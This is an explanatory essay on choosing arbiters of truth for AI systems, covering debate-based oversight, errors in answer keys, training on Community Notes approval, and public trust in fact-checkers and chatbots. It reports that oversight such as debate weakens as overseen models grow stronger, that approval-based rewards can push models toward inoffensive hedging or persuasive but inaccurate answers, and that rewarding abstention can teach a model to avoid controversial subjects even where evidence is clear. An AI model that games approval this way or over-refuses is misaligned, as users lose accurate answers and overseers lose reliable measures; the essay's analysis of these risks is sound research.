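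Replacing the human judges with AI gives mixed results. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges told to imitate the human participants reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the participants. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which debate and other forms of oversight worked less often as the overseen system grew stronger, so an auditor who can handle today's challengers may be unable to handle stronger ones next year.

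### Challengers that share blind spots

A challenge starts with a disagreement. On 16 of DeepFact's hidden claims, the student and the first AI were both wrong, and the first audit corrected none. Stronger challengers must have caught some of these errors later, because only 13 hidden claims were still wrong at the end.

Adding more challengers helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that on one set of test photographs, two AI judges missed almost all the labelling errors a human annotator found. Models trained on much the same web pages may also make the same factual errors. If several of them rely on the CDC's website, they could all challenge a correct verdict on vaccines and autism, and an auditor might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

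Using challenger models from several developers is a partial remedy. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges on the same panel opposing beliefs and let them discuss a debate. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed models from three companies and gave them different personas, judges in the minority were instead more likely to give up a wrong answer (27.8%) than a correct one (11.1%). But the cybersecurity audit also used a range of models, and most of them often agreed on a wrong answer. Human challengers who know things that aren't on the web would add more variety than a sixth or seventh model.

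### Mistakes that nobody challenges

Suppose an answer key for 100 questions contains ten wrong answers, and a model gives the same wrong answer as the key on four of them. If the developer reviews only the questions the model was marked wrong on, the review can correct the other six errors but will miss those four. A review like this can raise the model's score but cannot lower it.

Most of the reviews described above have this flaw. Wilde and colleagues report a review of claims that the AI had rejected and the experts had passed, but not of claims that the AI had passed and the experts had rejected. On SciFact, Huang and colleagues' fact-checker agreed with the key on 84.6% of claims. After examining only the disagreements, they put the fact-checker's accuracy at 94.7%. In four of their six audits, Ansari and colleagues looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. In the other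 two, they included questions whether or not the model had failed them, and found faults in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56.

Checking every answer is practical for a test of 50 questions but not for one of several thousand. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) describes how models picked out suspicious labels among 4,917 for people to review, and it suggests also checking a random sample of the labels that no model questioned. Suppose challengers dispute 100 verdicts in a key of 1,000, and an auditor finds five mistakes in a random sample of 100 from the other 900. The auditor can then estimate that about 45 of the 900 are wrong, though the true number could be anywhere from about 20 to 100. Sampling corrects few mistakes, but the developer learns how far to trust the verdicts that nobody has challenged.

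Developers on a tight budget can also review only some of the disputes. When Huang and colleagues replayed their experiment with a random half of the disagreements audited in each round, final accuracy was 85.3%, compared with 90.9% when the students audited all of them.

### Who is allowed to appeal?

A developer that decides who may challenge the answer key can keep out unwelcome challenges without ruling on them. In DeepFact, two of the three challengers were versions of the researchers' own fact-checker. The researchers then scored rival systems against the resulting key, which most of those systems had never had a chance to dispute. This doesn't invalidate the result, because no rival beat the fact-checker on the hidden claims, whose answers no challenge could change. But a company that ran appeals this way could unintentionally favor its own models.

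Huang and colleagues plan to hold audits only when a new fact-checker beats the current key on the hidden claims. This would save money and deter frivolous challenges, but it would also exclude a historian or a patients' group that has one good document on a single claim.

If everyone can appeal, a persistent challenger could overturn a correct verdict. If a mistaken challenge succeeds 17% of the time, as in DeepFact's first audit, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has about a 60% chance of winning at least once. The obvious defence is to reopen a settled verdict only for new evidence. Under that rule, the CDC's rewritten page would not reopen the question of vaccines and autism, because the argument that studies have not ruled out a link contains no new finding. A large study that did find a link would reopen it, whoever submitted the study.

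Outsiders can check whether a developer follows such rules if it publishes its rationales and a history of every version of the key. Huang and colleagues promise a public list of accepted revisions and want every score to be reported with the version of the key used to calculate it. They also plan to have experts recheck the key once updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, because it could drift towards the tendencies of the AI systems that challenge and audit it. The history should also include rejected challenges and the reasons for rejecting them, because a list of accepted revisions would not show that a developer had turned down every challenge from its critics.

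If a developer publishes all this, future models may learn the answers from the public record, and their scores will then partly measure memory. The developer can limit this by keeping some test claims secret and publishing their history when it retires them. Until then, outsiders have to take the developer's word for how it handled challenges to those claims, unless it lets an independent auditor see them.

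## What happens when verdicts become rewards and test answers

A wrong verdict used as a test answer gives an inaccurate measure of how good a model is, while one used as a reward in training changes what the model tells people.

### How a faulty key changes a score

Suppose a test consists of true-or-false claims. A model judges a share *a* of them correctly, and the answer key is wrong on a share *e*. If the model and the key make their mistakes independently, the model's score is:

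measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A model earns a point whenever its answer matches the answer key, including when both are wrong. If the key is wrong on 10% of claims, a perfect model scores 90%, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 82%.

The better model still comes first, but its lead shrinks from five points to four. A smaller lead is harder to tell from luck, so the test would need about 1.6 times as many questions to separate the two models as reliably.

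The damage is much worse when a model's mistakes aren't independent of the answer key's. Suppose the key comes from an arbiter who is right 90% of the time. A model that copies the arbiter scores 100%, while the model that is right 95% of the time still scores 86%, so the test scores it 14 points below a model that is wrong twice as often.

Real models probably fall somewhere between copying the arbiter and making entirely separate mistakes. A more general formula covers them all:

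measured accuracy = 1 − model's error rate − key's error rate + 2 × share of claims that both get wrong

Two models that are each right on 90% of claims can score differently against an answer key that is also right on 90%. A model that shares half of the key's mistakes scores 90%, while one that makes its mistakes independently scores 82%. The eight-point gap shows only that the first model shares more of the arbiter's mistakes, which can happen just because it was trained on the same websites the arbiter used.

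Real answer keys contain enough errors to affect results. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that, of 1,749 items reviewed from tests of AI fact-checking, 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed how the models ranked. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that the best model's accuracy on a set of difficult photographs rose from 42.5% to 53.0% when corrected labels also counted as right answers. It is usually easier to settle what a photograph shows than whether a political claim is true, so answer keys for contested facts are unlikely to have fewer errors.

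### Which mistakes training can absorb

Land points out that questions with no single best answer are a poor way to rank models but may still be usable in training, where the noise averages out over many examples. If raters pick the worse of two answers 10% of the time at random, the better answer still earns more reward on average, and the model learns to give it.

Averaging doesn't cancel out mistakes that all lean in the same direction. If raters reliably prefer a hedge when the subject is vaccines, training on their verdicts pushes the model towards hedging, and more data only reinforces the mistake. A developer who wants to train on an arbiter's verdicts therefore needs to know whether the arbiter's errors form a pattern, which a single error rate doesn't show.

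### Training a model on a crowd's approval

Developers commonly train chatbots on the preferences of a small group of hired raters. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a large and divided crowd instead, in a method called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*, or RLCF. Three of the paper's nine authors work on Community Notes at X, so they have an interest in showing that its ratings are useful for more than labelling posts.

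RLCF would work like this:

1. Collect a crowd's ratings of notes, as X already does.
2. Train a reward model to predict how different kinds of rater would rate a new note.
3. Combine those predictions into the note's expected intercept, the score that Community Notes uses for approval across camps.
4. Have a language model write many notes, and adjust it towards the ones with the highest expected scores.

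The reward model is necessary because people couldn't rate every draft that a language model writes during training.

The vaccine question shows how this reward might favour vague answers. In the earlier worked example, a note saying that studies have found no link between vaccines and autism scored 0.24. Suppose the language model also writes a note that only advises parents to talk to a doctor, and the reward model predicts a rating of 0.6 from each camp. That note would score 0.30, so training would favour it. It contains no false statement, but it doesn't answer the question.

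Li and colleagues warn that a model trained only to maximise the score would settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, and they suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research. That might make the notes more varied, but it would not stop the model from leaving out whatever one camp dislikes, since approval would still be part of the reward.

They also warn of notes that are persuasive but inaccurate, which is the more serious risk for a developer who wants correct answers. A model could learn to sound neutral and to assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim. Its reward can differ from the truth because the reward model mispredicts what raters would say or because the raters themselves are wrong. New ratings from people can correct the first problem but not the second.

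In *Beyond the Crowd*, experts reviewed notes that people had rated helpful but that failed a check of relevance or correctness. Some cited sources that didn't support them, some misread their sources, and some drew conclusions that went further than the evidence. A rater who doesn't open the link will probably miss all of these errors. The paper proposes checking relevance and correctness first, and considering helpfulness only for notes that pass. A developer could design a reward the same way, but would then need another arbiter to decide what is correct.

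*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) gives the name RLCF a second meaning, which is training a model on data about which papers other researchers cite more. Citations measure popularity, and the method doesn't require opposing camps to agree.

### What X has built

X's team has since trained a model on Community Notes data. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, a system that proposes notes on X. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, is a version of Grok with extra training on "what people previously found helpful". The paper doesn't disclose the exact reward, so it is unclear whether X predicts how different kinds of people would rate a note, as the original proposal suggested.

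Predicted approval also guides most of the steps around the writing:

- One model picks out posts that are likely to end up with a displayed note.
- Another chooses the best of up to three drafts from each writing model.
- A customised version of Grok rejects drafts that raters probably wouldn't approve.
- Once a note is up for rating, a further model checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

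In June 2026 the system drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000. X displayed about 3,600 of those, which made up 52% of all notes displayed that month.

The Community Writer does use evidence. Its writing models search the web and can skip a post if it isn't misleading or the sources are too thin. One filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages the note cites. But the team's stated aim is to maximise the number of notes that raters find helpful, and accuracy counts towards that only as far as raters notice it.

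X's limits on AI writers also encourage them to avoid claims that divide the camps. A writer with a 10% success rate can submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with a 20% success rate can submit up to 500. A note that ten or more people rate without reaching agreement lowers its writer's success rate. A chatbot has to answer, so one trained for the same kind of approval might learn to give whichever answer annoys the fewest people.

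X has also tried written feedback, which lets people explain to a model what is wrong with a note, not just show that they dislike it. Since February 2026, Grok has drafted some notes, contributors have rated them and suggested changes, and Grok has revised them. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 versions of these notes. Scores generally rose with revision, most clearly when a suggestion challenged the draft's main claim. Yet only 1.8% of the notes reached helpful status, partly because few people rated them. Suggestions that included a link or something else checkable did not raise scores detectably more than others, but that comparison covered only 285 revisions and could have missed a modest effect.

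For most of the past year, outsiders didn't know who ran the busiest AI writers. In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight of them had written half of the notes visible on X that month. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, then reported that X ran six accounts that had written 55% of the notes rated helpful in September. Volunteers still choose which notes appear.

X forbids using its content to train or fine-tune a foundation or frontier model, so other developers who want to copy this approach would probably have to recruit their own raters.

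### Do raters prefer notes written by AI?

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write one. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X labels AI notes, so raters could tell which were which.

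| Raters | AI notes: average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes: average share of "helpful" ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes, but the gap was only about six points among right-leaning raters, half as large as in the other groups. One possible reason is that the AI notes cited mainstream news outlets more often, though the study didn't test this.

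Despite these ratings, X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. AI writers must wait until enough users have flagged a post, so human notes usually came first. The typical human note had 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and X's formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18.

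The AI notes' lead over human notes is small. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave both the same rating 71% of the time. In the remaining cases, they preferred the AI note 54% of the time.

R Street Institute studied far more notes, 31,464 written by 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Although this seems to contradict Li and Bakker's result, their smaller study is better evidence about who writes better notes because it compared notes on the same posts, while R Street compared all notes on X. AI writers received posts that users had already flagged, while people wrote about whatever they liked. About 18% of the human notes also said that a post was *not* misleading. X never displays such notes, and AI writers can't submit them. Without them, the human rate would be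 about 11%.

R Street also reports that, among notes that received a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated helpful. But only a fifth of AI notes and an eighth of human notes received a verdict. X's software had also already blocked many notes on which the camps disagreed, so the figures are least informative about the most contested claims.

Neither study checked whether the notes were true. R Street's data on why raters marked notes "not helpful" suggest that tone accounts for much of the AI notes' advantage. These figures, worked out from its published percentages, show how often each criticism appeared as a share of all ratings:

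| Criticism | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 10% | 11% |
| Opinion or speculation | 9% | 14% |
| Argumentative or biased | 7% | 12% |
| Note not needed | 16% | 15% |

Raters called AI notes incorrect almost as often as human ones. The AI notes did better mainly because they sounded less opinionated. Raters can misjudge accuracy, and the AI and human notes were on different posts. To find out which notes are more accurate, someone would have to research a random sample of each, as medical experts did for Community Notes on COVID-19 vaccines.

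Raters do catch some errors. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note saying that MSNBC's footage of a large protest in Boston, filmed that month, was from 2017. X never displayed the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that was later taken down, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). A developer who collected posts from X as training data could have picked up the false claim without the ratings that kept the note hidden.

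### When arbiters learn from one another

A fact can pass through several arbiters on its way into a model:

1. A reporter or fact-checker establishes something, for example by phoning an election office.
2. An AI writer finds the article and cites it in a note.
3. Raters approve the note, often because they trust its source.
4. X trains its models on what raters have approved.
5. Those models write more notes, which cite the same kinds of source.

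AI writers depend more on the first step than human writers do. In Li and Bakker's data, 7.7% of AI notes cited Reuters and 3.9% cited Snopes, compared with 1.6% and 0.7% of human notes. R Street found that AI writers also commonly cited the Associated Press, AFP's fact-checks and PolitiFact.

Part of the reason is technical. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) explains that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. A person can read an official's explanation of an incident on Facebook, but the bot may have to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats it.

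Models are becoming sources too. In Li and Bakker's study, 2.6% of the human notes linked to Grok. Such a note can look like a volunteer's own research even if Grok's answer came from the same Reuters article that an AI writer cited.

If the note writer and the raters simply follow a fact-checker, the developer has one verdict rather than three. A model trained on the approved notes also learns which outlets win approval, and these may not be the most accurate.

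The circle still takes in new information as long as reporters keep phoning election offices. A developer can limit the harm by recording the original evidence behind each verdict and counting all verdicts that rest on the same article as one. It can also have people research a random sample of claims without seeing what the fact-checkers or the crowd decided. If their findings often differ from the answers the reward model scores highest, the model has probably learned to reward what the crowd likes.

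### How to encode a dispute that nobody has settled

Some claims have no verdict yet, but a developer still has to put something in the training data or the answer key. Take the claim that Iran's nuclear facilities "have been obliterated", a few days after an attack and before anyone has inspected the sites. There are at least four ways to encode it:

| Method | What the developer records | What a model learns |
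|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | Nothing | Nothing new, so its other training data decide the answer |
| Give a probability | "40% likely to be true" | How much doubt to express |
| Reward a fair account | What each side says and the evidence it has | To describe the disagreement |
| Date the verdict | "Unconfirmed", with the date | That the answer may have changed since |

**Dropping the claim** works best for tests. *Verifying the Verifiers* moved its ambiguous items into a separate set, which kept them from distorting the ranking but still let researchers see how models handled them. In training, dropping a claim doesn't make a model cautious about it. If most of the web pages the model learned from say the facilities were obliterated, it will probably say so too.

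A developer can instead keep the claim and reward the model for declining to answer. *Better with Experience* (2026) describes a system for writing health notes that can abstain when the evidence can't support a reliable correction. In a test, the penalty for mistakes determines how cautious a model should be. If a right answer gains one point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses three points, it should answer only above 75%. But if the developer rewards declining on every controversial subject, the model may learn to avoid such subjects even when the evidence is clear.

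A probability keeps more information than a true-or-false verdict. Suppose an arbiter gives many claims a 70% chance of being true, and 70% of them turn out to be true. One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. A model that assigns every claim 100% gets an average penalty of 0.30, one that assigns 50% gets 0.25, and one that assigns 70% gets 0.21, so a model scores best when it is as confident as the evidence justifies.

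The right probability is hard to find. The share of people who believe a claim doesn't measure how likely it is to be true. Among people in the Annenberg survey who took a side on vaccines and autism, 37% chose the CDC's new position. Using that share as a probability would teach a model that there is a 37% chance the CDC's doubts are justified. Forecasters with a good track record could supply better numbers for claims that events will settle. A probability makes less sense when a dispute is about wording, such as how many states count as "most".

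**A fair account** is more useful in such cases. The developer rewards answers that state the main positions accurately, give the evidence for each and identify what would settle the question. A crowd could help here, but unlike in RLCF, raters would judge only whether the answer describes their own side's position fairly, not whether they agree with its conclusion. An answer could then explain why some parents worry about vaccines, earn their approval for fairness, and still say that studies have found no link.

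If a grader gives the same marks for each side's evidence, the model will learn false balance, finding something to say for both sides however weak one of them is. So the developer has to decide whether a dispute is unsettled and how much weight each position deserves. A developer who marked the question of whether vaccines cause autism as unsettled would teach the model something false.

**Dating the verdict** takes little effort and can be combined with the other methods. CJR reported that one AI writer on X described a September 2025 incident as happening "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Trump's first term did end then, but the description left out his second. If training examples include the date of each verdict, a model is more likely to learn to qualify its answers with "as of March" or to search for newer information.

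Test answers need dates too. If the answer key lists the damage to Iran's facilities as unconfirmed and inspectors later publish their findings, the test will mark a model wrong for using them. The developer could give each unsettled verdict an expiry date and stop counting the question after that date until someone has rechecked the answer.

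## Whose verdicts people accept

Users may reject a verdict even if the developer chose the arbiter carefully, dated the verdict and rechecked it on time. Their acceptance depends partly on whether they trust the arbiter, which is a separate question from whether the arbiter has any right to decide for them.

### Trust without a mandate

After the CDC stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn, the American Academy of Pediatrics continued to recommend it. Asked whose advice they would accept, 42% of Americans surveyed chose the academy and 11% chose the CDC, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark divide*. Americans were thus more willing to trust the academy, whose leaders they have no say in choosing, than the CDC, which has a democratic mandate.

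Trust also depends on who is in charge. The share of Democrats who trust the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% between 2025 and 2026, according to de Beaumont's *Trust in CDC falls*, a report on a poll of 2,205 adults. PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026) noted a rise among Republicans from 63% to 67%. Democrats had good reason to trust the agency less after it rewrote its page on autism. But a developer that chose its medical arbiter by opinion poll would have picked the CDC for everyone in 2025 and only for Republicans a year later.

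People trust AI chatbots more than the companies that make them. In surveys across 70 countries by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, 55% of people trusted chatbots and only about 34% trusted AI companies (*2025 Global Dialogues Index*). Part of the gap may come from the wording, because CIP asked whether chatbots act in people's best interests, but asked whether companies "do what is right" (*A global snapshot of trust and AI*). Even so, many people who trust a chatbot's answers have evidently not agreed that its maker should decide what is true.

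### Which judges people would accept

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans who should decide whether a social media post is harmfully misleading. Each person rated 20 imaginary juries, assuming that each had made a decision they disagreed with. This is a sensible way to measure legitimacy, since people will accept almost any judge who agrees with them. For each jury, they scored five statements from 1 to 7, including that it "can be trusted" and that it "should be the authority". The researchers averaged the five scores, so the results combine trust with the right to decide.

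The ratings below are calculated from the published estimates. Every jury here has three members who judge alone, and the members of the public have not passed any test.

| Who decides | Average rating (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as doctors for medical claims | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Members of the public, politically balanced | 3.61 |
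| Members of the public, nationally representative | 3.45 |
| Users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

Survey respondents gave the head of a social media company about as much standing as a coin flip. An AI developer's policy team might have more standing than its chief executive, but the survey didn't include such a team.

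Politically balanced juries scored almost half a point higher than juries of ordinary platform users. Juries of 30 scored higher than juries of three, but increasing the size to 3,000 brought no further gain. Scores also rose when members had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning and, for most juries, when members could discuss the content. A representative jury of 30 with both features scored 4.21, about the same as experts who judged alone, while experts who talked to each other scored 4.33.

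Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the opposite. But Republicans still preferred experts to a basic lay jury, and they generally rated lay juries higher for passing the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans' lower ratings of experts may have more to do with who the experts are than with what they know. If so, a developer could win over some Republicans by recruiting experts with varied politics, without lowering its standards.

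The public likes juries that discuss a case, but discussion did not make groups more accurate in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment. A panel could get both public acceptance and accuracy by having members vote alone, discuss the claim and vote again, and by publishing both votes.

People also need more than impartiality to accept a verdict. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) asked Facebook users about moderation by paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, participants considered algorithms the most impartial but expert panels more legitimate.

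### Why people can prefer experts but trust notes more

Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, seem at first to contradict these results. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts from X, half of them misleading. One group saw no fact-checks. For the others, each misleading post carried a one-line flag from experts, a one-line flag from the community, or a real Community Note explaining what was wrong. People rated their trust in each fact-check, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

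| | Flag only | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From experts | 0.59 | Not tested |
| From the community | 0.57 | 0.63 |

When neither side gave reasons, people trusted experts slightly more, as in Martel and colleagues' survey. The explanation raised trust about three times as much as the experts' name did. If the two effects add up, an explanation written by experts would score about 0.65, but nobody in the experiment saw one. The results therefore don't show that people prefer the crowd's judgment to professionals' judgment. Professionals can also give reasons, as Meta's fact-checkers did.

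The notes had another advantage because the researchers used only ones that X had displayed. Trusting a source more also doesn't necessarily mean learning more from it. Notes improved people's ability to tell misleading posts from others by 6.4 points, and expert flags improved it by 6.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Chatbots change people's minds even when they are wrong

Martel and colleagues' participants didn't want an algorithm in charge, but people who use a chatbot to check facts tend to believe it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) studied 705 Americans, who rated their trust in political headlines, asked a chatbot about each one, and rated their trust again. The chatbot had a left-leaning and a right-leaning version, each with its own news sources. In the first experiment everyone used both, and in the second people chose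 one.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot called it true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot called it false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The trust scale ran from 1 to 5, so these are large changes. A wrong verdict on a true headline did about as much harm as a right verdict did good. An answer of "unverifiable" lowered average trust in three of the four comparisons. The chatbot's politics made little difference.

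Other recent experiments also find AI verdicts persuasive. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 people and found effects similar to those of professional fact-checks in earlier studies. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, showed posts endorsing statements by President Trump to 1,450 Republicans. Labels credited to AI reduced reactions to false posts more reliably than labels credited to independent fact-checkers, though labels in general had a small effect (1.8 points, from a baseline of 57.5%).

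An older study, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found no such benefit, probably because its chatbot was poor at recognizing true headlines. He and colleagues note that it called only 15% of them true.

People may object to an algorithm in the abstract and still follow one that explains itself, just as they trusted notes more than flags. Martel and colleagues also ran their survey in 2023, before most people had used chatbots much. Either way, a developer can't treat users' willingness to believe its chatbot as permission to decide for them or as a sign that the chatbot is right.

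### Deference to experts

One view is that the people who know most about a question should settle it. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism wants the correct answer, and people who have studied the question are more likely to have it. The surveys suggest that most Americans would accept letting experts decide if they had to choose one arrangement.

Knowing more doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. A dietitian may know what someone should eat without having any right to choose their dinner. Defenders of expertise can reply that a chatbot doesn't force anyone to agree, so whoever settles facts for it needs much less authority than a legislator does. This reply is good as long as users can see who decided and can easily find another view, but it is weaker when most people ask one of a few chatbots and don't know whose verdict they are getting.

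Somebody also has to choose the experts, usually without being one, which is the problem Goldman described. After Kennedy replaced the vaccine committee, both sides could say they were deferring to a panel of qualified people. Deferring to experts therefore also requires a rule about who appoints them, which expertise in vaccines doesn't supply.

### Democratic authority and a legal duty to tell the truth

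On a democratic view, the people affected by the verdicts should control whoever makes them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, want the law to require AI providers to align their models with truth "through open, democratic processes". They worry more about *careless speech* than about obvious fabrications. Careless speech is their term for confident, plausible answers that contain small errors, oversimplify or are biased. Each answer does little harm, but over time such answers could make what a society knows less accurate and less varied.

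Wachter and colleagues searched European Union law for an existing duty of this kind and found a few, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. The most promising precedent was a German case in which a court held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The duty Wachter and colleagues propose would also push providers to use plural and representative sources.

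An obvious objection is that voting doesn't make a claim true. Judging by the party split in the Annenberg survey, a national vote on whether vaccines cause autism might have produced the right answer, while a vote in a strongly Republican state might have produced the wrong one. Wachter and colleagues' own criticism of language models supports the objection. They complain that models tend to repeat whatever appears most often in their training data, which treats truth as a matter of consensus. Polling the public would make the same mistake by relying on a consensus of voters.

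Developers make many decisions that evidence can't settle, and the objection doesn't apply to those. They have to decide how strong the evidence must be before a chatbot says a flat "no", whether to pass or reject unclear claims, and who appoints the experts. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could decide these questions and leave verdicts on vaccines to people who read the studies. Martel and colleagues' results suggest that the public would accept a panel of about 30 people who had to show some knowledge and could talk to each other.

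Enforcing the duty would be harder. A court that punished a company for an untrue answer would first have to rule on what was true, so it would become the arbiter. A government could also use such a law for its own ends, much as an American agency could invoke the "truth-seeking" rule for the chatbots it buys. The requirement for representative sources could also cause trouble, because leaving out the CDC's new page, a prominent official source, might look unrepresentative.

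A narrower duty would avoid some of this. The law could require a company to record its evidence, name its arbiters and correct demonstrated mistakes. Judges could check most of that without deciding scientific questions. But a company could follow every step and still give wrong answers.

### Showing several verdicts

A developer could also consult several arbiters and show users where the arbiters disagree. Nobody could then change the chatbot's answer by taking control of one arbiter, and users could judge the sources for themselves.

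If users could pick their own arbiter, many would pick one that shares their politics. In He and colleagues' second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This did less harm than it could have, because both chatbots gave the correct verdict on most headlines. But the researchers had told both to cite fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible, so the two differed more in tone and selection than in their facts. Chatbots on X differ more. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI service, gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false, so a user who saw both verdicts would not know which to believe.

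Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, proposes that an AI system separate verified facts, contested interpretations and the assumptions behind them. It could also stage a debate between recognisable viewpoints. He insists that this isn't relativism, since some claims would still count as false, and he calls the idea largely untested.

Under Asmolov's scheme, someone would still have to decide which claims belong among the verified facts, as with any fair account of a dispute. But users could see which claims the developer had included and object to those choices.

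### Can one arbiter serve many countries?

Asmolov worries most that governments are taking over fact-checking. Russia's state-backed project War on Fakes endorses claims that suit the government and dismisses others as manipulation. Russia also sponsors a Global Fact-Checking Network, whose name resembles that of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which accredited Meta's partners. A developer looking for an international body of fact-checkers could choose the Russian-sponsored one by mistake.

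Such verdicts can be built into national AI systems. Asmolov cites journalists' tests in which the Russian chatbots GigaChat and YandexGPT heavily censored questions about the war in Ukraine, while China's DeepSeek declined to discuss sensitive Chinese subjects. These tests date from early 2025 and covered few questions. But Russia, China and other members of the BRICS group have since called for national AI models to counter Western dominance, and Russia has begun drafting a ban on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Asmolov fears that rival systems will give conflicting versions of the truth.

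The case for national arbiters can be an excuse for censorship, but it also has merit. If an American developer had used the CDC as its medical arbiter worldwide, parents in Kenya would have received the doubts about autism that Kennedy put on the agency's website, even though Kenyans had no vote on the government that appointed him. Foreign arbiters also know less about local rumours. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots influence people's views, includes one proposal that chatbots rely mainly on "globally recognized authoritative sources" and another that they rely mainly on organisations in the user's own country.

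The right source depends on the question. Governments recommend different vaccines, so a national body is the right source on its country's recommendations. But whether vaccines cause autism has the same answer everywhere, so a developer that gave different answers in different countries would be wrong in at least one of them. One standard of evidence can therefore serve many countries, with local experts finding and interpreting the evidence on local claims. National bodies also don't represent everyone in their countries, as the Oversight Board's concern about minorities showed.

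A developer can test its chatbot by asking it the same question in many languages and from many countries. Asmolov mentions that American models have given distorted answers to political questions in Chinese. Where two answers differ, the developer should be able to point to a difference between the places. If the only difference is that one government forbids the true answer, the chatbot should at least say that the law limits what it can tell the user. Some governments would forbid even that, and the developer would then have to choose between misleading people and leaving the country.

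### From a visible label to a trained-in verdict

Most of these experiments told people who the judge was, or at least showed them a verdict they could recognise as one. When a developer trains a verdict into a model, users aren't told who made it and can't recognise it as a verdict.

| | Label on a post | Verdict trained into a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| What people see | The claim, the verdict and usually its source | An answer |
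| How far it reaches | One post and its copies | Every user who asks, and other tasks that touch on the claim |
| Who is likely to notice a mistake | The post's author, or any reader | Someone who compares many answers |
| How to correct it | Remove the label | Change the instructions or sources now, and retrain later |

Readers who distrust PolitiFact can discount its label, but they can't discount its influence on a chatbot's answer unless they know about it. They may believe the answer because they trust the chatbot. A chatbot can also include a verdict that nobody requested. A teacher who has a chatbot draft a letter about school vaccinations may send every parent its hedge on whether vaccines cause autism, even though the teacher never asked about that.

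A chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources is closer to a platform with labels, since users can check the cited pages. But they can't see which pages the developer's ranking left out.

### What disclosure and appeal would look like

Naming the arbiter may make people less willing to accept its verdicts. When Renault and colleagues told people that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently, though naming Perplexity had no such effect. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment on how people judge arguments, comments labelled as human got an average trust rating of 3.69, compared with 2.88 for those labelled as AI. A developer that wants its answers believed therefore has a reason not to disclose their source. But people who accept a verdict only because they don't know its source haven't accepted the arbiter as legitimate.

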